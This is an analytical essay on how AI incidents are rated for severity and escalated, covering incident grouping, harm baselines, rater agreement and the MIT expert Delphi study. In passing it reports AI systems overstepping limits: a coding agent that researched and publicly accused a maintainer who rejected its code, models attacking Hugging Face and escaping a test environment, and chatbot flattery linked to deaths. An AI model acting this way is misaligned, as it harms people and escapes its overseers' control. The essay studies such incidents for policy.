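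The paper's ratings aren't fully consistent. It rates the Grok images as a group at level 3 in one part and at level 4 to 5 in another. The main text rates the chatbot case below level 4 in every category, but an appendix puts it at level 4 because of the deaths. The paper also discards the military case, the most severe of the ten, as out of scope, even though criterion 2 excludes no domain.

These problems matter less for showing that a rule can fail, because one clear case is enough for that.

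### Three million images

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts on 5 and 6 January 2026 and found that it produced an average of about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour. The other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Gomez and colleagues describe Oh's figure as the number of non-consensual images Grok produced an hour at its peak, but it is an hourly average and covers images whether or not anyone had checked for consent.

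The figure of three million is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and classed 12,995 as sexualised. It also found 101 that probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error could make that total a fifth too high or too low. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a more cautious total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

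The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) dates the three million images to the period from 29 December to 9 January. That averages more than 10,000 an hour, so 6,700 an hour was probably not the peak, unless the two counts define a sexualised image very differently.

The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database each record all of this as one incident. A simple count of incidents therefore gives three million images the same weight as the football camera that kept following a bald referee.

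Rating each image separately misses their combined harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3, and three million scores of 2 never add up to a 4 unless a rule combines them. Their fourth criterion does combine them, but in their more detailed assessment even the whole group only reached level 3. The upper levels of the MIT scale mostly depend on harms such as deaths, financial losses and damaged infrastructure, and humiliation isn't among them. The severity test played no part in the case's escalation, which happened because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, proving that the harm had crossed borders.

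Some of the victims were children, but this did not change the rating either. The MIT scale's newer category for child sexual exploitation should fix part of this problem.

### Level 3 in several categories

The chatbot case covers hospital stays, deaths and divorces that people have linked to long conversations with chatbots from several companies. In the paper's main text, it reaches level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. Criterion 5 requires level 4 in a single category, so a harm that reaches only level 3 doesn't meet it, whether in one category or four.

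Ordinal levels can't be added together, but one can count how many thresholds an incident passes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, already works this way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of several thresholds. They include:

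- more than 10% of the service's users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- more than 24 hours' duration
- effects in two or more EU countries
- more than €100,000 in losses

A 30-hour outage in two countries is therefore major even if it affects 5% of users and costs €40,000. (A malicious intrusion can qualify without a second threshold.)

An AI scale could similarly treat level 3 in three categories as equivalent to level 4 in one, but it would risk counting the same harm more than once. A picture of Maddie in dental floss is harmful content, an invasion of privacy and arguably a violation of her rights, but it is one injury to one person. DORA's thresholds overlap less, since an outage's length and the number of countries it affects are separate facts. Before raters count categories this way, someone would have to check which categories' ratings usually rise together.

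### Near misses

Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Some of the agents' accounts had permission to use financial services. Moltbook secured the database within hours of learning of the exposure, which kept the actual harm well below the level 4 or 5 it could have reached.

Criterion 8 requires that the averted harm would have been at least level 4 and that the same weakness could plausibly exist elsewhere. Moltbook meets both conditions. A weaker case is the coding agent that responded to a software maintainer's rejection of its code by researching him and publishing a blog post accusing him of bias. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm 2 to 3 but issued an alert because it could reach 4 or 5 if many agents did the same.

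The agent did publish the post, so no harm was averted. Nearly every failure would be severe if it happened often enough, so a rater who is allowed to assume more occurrences can classify any incident as a near miss. It would be safer to change only the lucky circumstance that limited the harm. For Moltbook, that means asking what would have happened if criminals had found the database before the researchers did.

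Gomez and colleagues also point out that harm averted by a working safeguard is different from harm averted by chance, though their criterion treats the two alike. An incident record could state what happened, what nearly happened and what prevented it. Someone choosing what to fix could then start with the incidents where chance prevented the harm.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

The three events in criterion 3 lead to escalation before anyone has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues justify this by arguing that there is little time to intervene, that severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and that no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them. If escalation required a death, the developer might never learn that it had something to report.

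There is a precedent in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single mild case of smallpox.

None of the ten incidents met criterion 3, although the ricin plot would have if investigators had confirmed that AI helped to make the poison. The test therefore gives little evidence of how these triggers would work. Even the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, three months after the paper appeared, might not have met the criterion. It depends on whether the developer can still intervene or shut the system down, and a developer can often switch off a model that has already broken out of its test environment.

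### What developers' own figures show

Psychological harm from chatbots is hard to treat as an incident. Gomez and colleagues call it a standing condition, meaning that it continues across a population with no distinct start or end. The best information on its size comes from the developers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show certain signs in a given week. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time.

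| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Gomez and colleagues also apply the 0.07% figure to suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI reports those separately, at about twice that rate. The three groups overlap, so the number of users with at least one sign is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

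These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Someone who describes a delusion to a chatbot may have had it for years. People in distress may use chatbots more because they have nobody else to talk to, and some of them may benefit from doing so.

Many of the flagged users may not be ill. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it will flag about 240 real cases and 500 false ones. That is about 0.07% of users, and only about a third of them are flagged correctly.

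Measuring ChatGPT's own effect would require a comparison. OpenAI could release a safer model to a random half of its users first and see whether signs of crisis become rarer in that half than in the other half. OpenAI reports that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by about 65%, but this figure doesn't measure what happened to the people who read the answers.

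Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for a less obvious harm, which they call "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In one pattern, users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending it.

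Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Mild forms appeared in one in 50 to one in 70. Sharma and colleagues stress that they measured potential, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. A few transcripts did, because users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, some of them saying "it wasn't me".

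Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Systems that rely on complaints can miss such conversations, because people who are pleased with a conversation won't report it as an incident.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes only from conversations on which users had left feedback, so it may reflect a change in the chatbot or in the kind of user who leaves feedback.

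### Grouping incidents by cause

When a harm consists of separate events, the most direct fix is to rate related events together. DORA also requires this. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. A similar rule under the cybersecurity directive NIS2, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, uses the same period but combines only the incidents' financial losses.

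Suppose a faulty update crashes a bank's payment app three times in four months. Each crash locks out 40,000 different clients and costs €40,000, which is below both thresholds. Together, the crashes affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them.

Gomez and colleagues adapt the idea to AI by grouping incidents that share one of three kinds of cause. They count incidents involving the same model or component as related if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The limit is 60 days for incidents that share a type of use, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, such as excessive flattery.

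The severity rating depends heavily on how harms are grouped into incidents. If flattery by three companies' chatbots contributes to 40 deaths per company, grouping by company gives three incidents at level 3. Grouping by behaviour gives one incident with 120 deaths, which is level 4 and leads to escalation. An official who wants a severe rating can therefore get one by defining the cause broadly, and a company can avoid one by insisting that its model is unique.

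Time has a similar effect, because in this framework a group keeps growing as long as each new incident arrives before the window closes. A companion chatbot that contributed to one death a month would reach 100 deaths, and level 4, after about eight years, even if it had not become more dangerous. The windows can also be too short. Investigators linked parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after the events, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired group.

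Officials can manage both problems by defining the group before they add up the harm, and by publishing the period and the number of people exposed next to the rating. A hundred deaths in eight years and a hundred deaths in a week would still get the same rating, but readers could see the difference.

Grouping incidents also costs money. AFME, a trade association for banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, objected to a draft of the DORA rules because firms would have to find the root cause of every incident, however trivial, to know whether it belonged to a group. AFME also expected the rules to produce too many reports. Majewski (2026), in *DORA Review*, reports that the first annual review covers 3,383 major incidents. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that two-thirds of them caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The thresholds may be too low, or firms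 may have caught problems early. It is hard to tell which, partly because firms still report inconsistently across sectors and countries, as Pillsbury, another law firm, points out.

AI companies would find it harder than banks to detect a repeated fault. A bank can search its own records for one, but no AI company can see whether a rival's chatbot has the same fault. Only a central body with reports from all the companies could check.

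### A threshold for abnormal change

Grouping incidents doesn't work for harms that continue indefinitely, because there is always another incident to add to the group. A chatbot with users all over the world will always be causing some harm in more than one country, so it permanently meets criterion 6. People soon ignore an alert that never stops, but if it were switched off, nobody would notice when the harm got worse.

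In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose borrowing from how financial firms monitor fraud. Some fraud happens every week, and firms raise the alarm only when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and Machado want similar agreed baselines for chatbot harm and non-consensual deepfakes.

Here is how one such threshold might work, with invented numbers. A chatbot has 100 million weekly users. In a normal week, 70 in every million show signs of a crisis and get a harmful reply. This rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3.5. The company must notify the regulator when the rate exceeds the baseline by three standard deviations:

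$$\text{threshold} = 70 + 3 \times 3.5 = 80.5 \text{ per million}$$

After an update, the rate rises to 84. That is above the threshold, and it means 1,400 more people than usual got a harmful reply that week. The company now has to find out whether the rise came from the update or from something else, such as a change in the detection software.

The multiplier determines how many false alarms there are. If the ordinary variation follows a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 14 years, and a threshold of two gives more than one a year. A regulator that monitored five types of harm at ten companies would get three or four false alarms a year with the higher threshold and about 60 with the lower one.

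A slow decline in safety can also go unnoticed if the company recalculates the baseline every week from the previous 12 weeks. A rate that grows by 0.5% a week will be 30% higher after a year, but in a typical week it will be only about 3% above the recent average. If the baseline were fixed at 70, the same rise would cross the threshold after about 28 weeks.

More seriously, this method treats the current rate of harm as normal. In the example, 7,000 people get a harmful reply in an ordinary week, and this does not trigger the alarm. The Bank of England instead asks financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. An AI regulator would also need such a limit, and the current rate might already exceed it. At present each developer in effect chooses its own baseline, and nobody can compare OpenAI's with Anthropic's because the two companies measure different things.

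Monitoring also misses harms in places it doesn't cover. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of the images it sampled from Grok's account on X around the end of December, and in under 10% by mid-January. Someone monitoring only X would have seen a large improvement, but Grok's website and app could still produce images far more explicit than those on X. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers of models anyone can download can't readily observe incidents at all, so reports would have to come from the companies that build products on those models.

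## Who assigns severity ratings and how far they agree

Most of the ratings discussed so far came from a language model that had read press reports. Incident database editors, expert panels and members of the public also judge how severe AI harms are. These raters have different information and often answer slightly different questions, so some of their disagreements aren't about severity.

| Rater | What they see | What they produce | How researchers measure agreement |
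|---|---|---|---|
| Database editors and annotators | Press reports, court documents, company statements | A record of each incident, sometimes with labels for harm | Two people label the same incidents separately |
| Language models | The same reports, or a summary of them | A severity level for every type of harm in every incident | Compare the model with people, or with its own earlier answers |
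| Expert panels | Their own knowledge and other experts' comments | Probabilities of future harm | Check how widely the answers spread |
| The public and people affected | Their own experience, or a short description in a survey | Ratings of severity or concern | Compare countries or groups |

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a rating is right. Two people who read the same incomplete article may both miss the worst harm in the case.

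### Database editors and missing facts

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes what the database's editors learned in seven years of cataloguing. The database then held just over 750 incidents, about half as many as the MIT tracker now classifies, but the editors' main difficulties had little to do with its size.

Editors work from public information, so they often don't know how many people a system harmed or how it worked. The developer may know some of this, but other facts are lost for good, for example because the system kept no logs or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reporting. Even when reports are complete, it can remain unclear whether the AI caused the harm.

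The Dutch childcare benefits case was hard to record for another reason. The editors could not tell when the tax authority had introduced the faulty part of its system, or when the harm ended. Many children from the accused families went into foster care, and a child does not return home just because the authority corrects its files. Someone who rated the case from early reports about stopped payments would have counted the financial loss but missed the foster care placements, which were probably the gravest harm.

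The annotators who applied CSET's harm categories to the database kept disagreeing even after CSET had refined its definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal backgrounds. Annotators often could not tell whether an intangible harm had occurred or only might have.

A second set of labels in the database, for technical causes of failure, makes uncertainty clearer. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on. Severity ratings could use the same format. A rater could record the loss of benefits in the Dutch case as known and the harm to children as potential, then update the record when better evidence becomes available.

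The missing numbers can matter a great deal. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses the database to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users in 2025. The twelve matching entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of that range comes from a few entries that each cover many people, such as one based on OpenAI's figures.

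Under the framework, analysts give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A severity scale needs a similar option, because unreported harms otherwise end up at level 1. Mylius's tool partly addresses this by giving each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough detail, so readers can treat a low-confidence level 1 as closer to "unknown" than to "negligible".

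### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters choose the same level. It can be misleading when most cases get the same rating. If 90% of incidents involve no physical harm, two raters who assign level 1 to every incident without reading about it will agree 100% of the time.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this and also takes account of how far apart the raters are. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two raters score ten incidents:

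| | Incidents 1–7 | Incident 8 | Incident 9 | Incident 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

They agree on eight incidents out of ten. To calculate kappa, one squares the difference between the two ratings of each incident and takes the average, $D_{\text{observed}}$. One then does the same for every possible pairing of a rating by A with a rating by B, which gives the disagreement expected by chance, $D_{\text{chance}}$:

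$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}} = 1 - \frac{0.8}{1.28} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is conventionally called "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so these raters reach only "fair" agreement. If they had given a 2 instead of a 3 wherever they disagreed, they would still have matched on eight incidents, but kappa would have been 0.76.

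The squared differences treat the levels as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. A disagreement between levels 3 and 4 for physical harm might be the difference between 50 deaths and 500,000, yet it counts the same as one between a bruise and a broken leg.

Researchers who study incidents also use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works even when some ratings are missing. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders separately labelled 150 of the 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

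### Language models against human experts

The tracker data that Giudici and colleagues analysed contain 44,940 severity ratings. Few organisations could pay people to produce or even check that many, so the quality of the model's ratings matters a lot.

Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. He published that figure in April 2025, when the scale ran from 0 to 10, so it is weak evidence of how often the model errs on the current five-level scale.

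The developers of the MIT AI Incident Tracker claim that the model matches expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other, and they cite a forthcoming article as support. The nearest published evidence is a pilot study from June 2026, in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents. Each reviewer rated ten types of harm per incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, which the Initiative compared with ratings from eight language models.

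The two reviewers' kappa for severity was only 0.31. Several models matched or exceeded this, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. So the tracker's statement holds in the pilot, but mainly because the experts agreed so little with each other. The result is also fragile because most incidents cause only a few types of harm. Most of the 100 ratings were therefore probably 1, and kappa would depend on how the reviewers rated a few serious cases.

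The comparison probably also favours the models. Each reviewer was scored against the other, while the models were scored against a consensus, which should contain fewer individual mistakes. If the reviewers' errors were independent and equally large, and the consensus was the average of their ratings, an equally accurate third reviewer would score about 0.37 against it. If discussion had removed every error from the consensus, that reviewer would score about 0.47. A model that scores 0.31 against the consensus could therefore be worse than a typical reviewer. Three models scored clearly above 0.31 and might pass this stricter test as well. A larger study could settle the question by recruiting a third reviewer who takes no part in the consensus.

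One of those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the least consistent model in the pilot. Across all the classification tasks, it repeated its answer only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. An inconsistent model can do well in one run and give an incident a different severity in the next, which is a problem for a public record.

The pilot did not cover the three categories later added to the tracker. Agreement on psychological and epistemic harm may well be lower because both are intangible.

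Language models did better in studies of related tasks. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a model labelled how organisations had responded to incidents in 300 records. Agreement, measured as the number of labels two raters shared divided by the number either had used, was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks an incident involved. Its kappa against the researchers' consensus was 0.76, which counts as substantial agreement but was below the researchers' reference level. These tasks mostly require finding facts in a text, so models may do worse on severity, which also requires judging how much those facts matter.

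A model's rating errors distort totals more than a person's do, even if both make equally many mistakes. When ten people each misjudge cases in their own way, their errors partly cancel out, but a model that consistently rates humiliation one level too low distorts every count in the same direction.

The method for combining articles can also introduce errors. The OECD's monitor gives an event the most common label among its articles. An event with three articles is therefore classified as a hazard if two of them describe a hazard, even if the third is the latest and reports that someone has since died.

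### The public and the people affected

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest content to the worst. But people in different countries disagreed considerably about which content was worse, so a platform that applies one ranking everywhere will have the wrong priorities for some of its users. Averages of severity levels may also be misleading, because the exponential pattern suggests that people see a much bigger gap between the top two levels than between the bottom two.

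Surveys about AI more often measure concern than perceived severity. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts. In both groups, 55% were very or extremely concerned about biased decisions, while 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were that concerned about job losses. But concern combines severity with likelihood. The experts may have thought losing a job is just as bad as the public does, but expected fewer people to lose theirs.

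Answers also depend on the format of the question. When researchers asked the public about human extinction, estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower if people answered in odds instead of percentages, according to a reader's comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. That is like the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. People who choose a percentage may assume that a sensible answer lies between 1 and 99.

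People affected by an incident know about consequences that the press never reports. The man from Atlanta could say whether he lost his job while he was in jail, and the woman who lost €830,000 could say whether she can still pay her rent. But they usually don't know how often the system fails, and those who come forward may have suffered more than average. It would therefore make sense to ask them what happened and how it changed their lives, and let a rater who has read many cases choose the severity level.

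### How the MIT Delphi study worked

MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest attempt to collect expert judgements of severity. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk. About two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine participants worked at leading AI companies. Around 79% came from North America or Europe.

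The list of 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so the number of potential raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts distributed their 100 points according to how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

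The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers showed experts the spread of answers, the anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of them. 214 people completed all three rounds.

An expert's points can be turned into an average severity. Someone who gives 5 points to level 1, 10 to level 2, 35 to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 20 to level 5 has an average of 3.5. These were the five highest averages under business as usual:

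| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
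| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within this group means very little, because only 0.05 separates the top from the bottom. An expert could close that gap by moving 5 of the 100 points up one level. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. False information has an average severity just below the other four, but its probability of catastrophe is much lower than that of dangerous capabilities.

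Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2030, and gave every risk more than 5%. More than a million deaths or a loss of \$100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, which is level 5 on the MIT scale.

### Who the panel considered vulnerable

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and other people affected by AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers mostly had 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data typically had 2. Yet the experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for reducing the risks, and that the most vulnerable groups had at most moderate responsibility.

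Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They considered the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, highly or extremely vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy. They considered finance especially vulnerable to fraud and security flaws. Healthcare had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels, restaurants, farms, factories and the arts mostly had medians of 2 or 3.

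Some experts objected that these groupings hid the people who would suffer most. One wrote that a bank is highly vulnerable to a biased model, but the person refused a loan is "extremely vulnerable". Another thought users were not really exposed to attacks on AI systems, even though they would suffer the consequences. The study's definition of vulnerability covers both exposure and sensitivity to harm, so two experts could agree on the facts and still choose different scores.

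### How far the experts disagreed

The researchers counted a vulnerability rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a minimum share matched it exactly. That share is given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in a supplement. For the groups, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

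The definition of consensus explains part of that difference. A median of 5 is possible only if at least half the experts chose 5, so such a rating nearly always comes close to meeting the requirement for answers on the median. A median of 3 is possible with fewer than half choosing 3. For example, if 30% of experts chose 2, 40% chose 3 and 30% chose 4, everyone would be within one point of the median, but the rating would not count as a consensus.

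The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity. They report that experts differed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, and the intervals in the table make it possible to estimate by how much. Each interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, which shrinks as more experts answer. The standard deviation between individual experts is roughly:

$$\text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{\text{width of the interval}}{3.92} \times \sqrt{\text{number of experts}}$$

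The average answer for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points if all 120 people who claimed expertise in that risk answered. For the other four risks, the standard deviation is between 20 and 29 points. Answers can't go below 0%, so a spread this wide means that many experts answered well below the average and a smaller number far above it.

The published averages therefore may not describe a typical expert. If 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and 20 put it at 60%, the average is 13.6%, far above the estimate most of them gave. I think the medians would have made a better headline than the averages, or should at least have appeared beside them.

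The experts' written comments show the same split. In comments about AI systems that pursue their own goals, some experts expected models to be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030, while others thought that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the humans behind it. The two sides still disagreed after sharing such arguments over three rounds.

In a separate question, all 272 experts were asked to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, about half the top figure. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Specialists may have rated overreliance as less severe than outsiders would, or people may worry about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture.

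### Do the 24 probabilities fit together?

If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would follow directly from the panel's figures. Using the lowest values consistent with the results, 10% for 18 risks and 5% for the other six, it is:

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 89\%$$

The researchers warn against reading the study as showing that a catastrophe is almost certain, and few people who cite it would say they believe that. The researchers didn't ask about the combined probability of the catastrophes, which they expect to be correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the figures should not be combined because the categories overlap.

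The risk categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and weak governance mostly do damage by making other risks worse, so the same disaster could appear under four or five headings.

However, even if all 24 risks described the same event, the panel's averages would imply at least a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years, because the total can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest catastrophe. If the risks came down to five independent causes with a 15% chance each, the total would be 56%. The actual total depends on how much the risks overlap, which nobody has measured.

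### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

The forecast may be less dramatic than it sounds, because experts seem to have understood the threshold in different ways. One expert, commenting on false information, wrote that scams cost around \$10 billion a year in Australia alone and that the global figure was far above "the catastrophic \$20B level". The scale has no \$20 billion level, but \$20 billion a year comes to \$100 billion over five years, so this expert apparently added up losses over the whole forecast period.

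It is reasonable to read a question about harm over five years as asking for the total. On that reading, millions of ordinary frauds could add up to a catastrophe without any single event that people would recognise as a disaster, and 89% might not be surprising. But the average for false information was only 12.8%, so most of the panel can't have both read the question this way and blamed AI for most of the losses. The published figures probably combine answers about the five-year total with answers about the worst single event, and a future survey could separate them by asking about each.

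It is also unclear what the experts compared the harm with. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Slattery's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the study, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might have become involved in activities that were already dangerous without increasing the risks.

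A member of the panel had raised much the same problem, using the example of a formula for kidney function that overestimates how healthy some patients' kidneys are, so that those patients miss out on transplants. Whether the formula causes dozens of deaths or prevents some depends on what doctors would use instead, and these patients may not be able to afford the better blood test. The survey didn't specify a comparison. Asking each expert for two probabilities, one for the world as it is and one for a world without AI in that role, would largely address the problem Grilo raised.

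The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for different types of harm are mismatched and that small changes to a threshold could move a risk above or below 10%. They also suspect that experts could picture a catastrophic attack more easily than slow social change, which may have raised the ratings for weapons relative to those for inequality. The scale did not cover harm to animals or to AI systems themselves. The researchers left the risk of harm to AI systems out of their charts because experts had not known how to rate it.

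### Are the experts well calibrated?

The Delphi researchers chose people who know about AI risks, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, so the experts may not be well calibrated. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. The researchers describe the results as a summary of belief. They note that volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues, and that experts rated their own fields, where they may be especially concerned.

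The 2022 forecasting tournament suggests how much severity ratings could depend on who assigns them. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 2.1%. For extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

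Those numbers can't simply replace the panel's. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT and defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, rather than the panel's one million. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years and usually have precedents, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

The Delphi researchers argue that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. For a probability of 10%, that range runs from 1% to 100%. The platform question they cite also has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or a loss of \$200 billion, and that number of deaths is a thousand times lower than the researchers' own threshold.

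The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The paper supports this with two American guidelines on dam safety. The panel could not base its estimates for AI on past failures, as engineers can for dams. Still, if the panel's figures were ten times too high, each of the 18 risks would have at least a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030, a level of risk few people would accept from a dam above their home.

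The researchers could learn more about calibration well before 2030 by asking the same experts how many incidents of each type of harm the tracker will rate at level 3 or above over the next twelve months, then checking the answers. If the forecasts were consistently too high, that would be a reason to lower the panel's figures, though accurate forecasts of ordinary harm wouldn't prove that the experts are right about catastrophes.

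## How ratings are combined into a ranking of harms

To rank harms, assessors must combine the ratings of the different harms in each incident, then combine the results across the incidents in each category. Both steps need a rule, and the choice of rule can change which harm ranks first, even if raters agree on every severity level.

### Three rules for one incident

Suppose a faulty update causes the hospital's skin cancer model to miss cancers, mainly on darker skin. Two patients die as a result, and the hospital spends \$200,000 on repeat examinations. On the ten-category MIT scale, physical harm is at level 3, differential treatment and financial loss are at level 2, and the other seven categories are at level 1.

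The retailer's new chatbot sends highly offensive messages, clearly discriminates against some customers, leaks identifiable data on 800 people and costs the company \$50,000. That puts four categories at level 2 and six at level 1.

| Rule | Hospital's model | Retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Take the worst level | 3 | 2 |
| Add all ten levels | 14 | 14 |
| Average all ten levels | 1.4 | 1.4 |
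| Average only the levels above 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Adding the levels gives an incident with two deaths the same score as one with none, and a fifth minor harm would rank the chatbot higher. Averaging all ten levels has the same problem because it divides every total by ten.

Averaging only the levels above 1 ranks the hospital's incident higher, but the discrimination and the extra cost then make it look less severe than the two deaths alone, which would average 3.0.

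Taking the worst level avoids these problems, and MIT FutureTech gave its Delphi panel this rule. But harms other than the worst one don't affect the rating. If the update had also exposed the records of 500,000 patients, which is level 3 for privacy, the incident would still get a 3.

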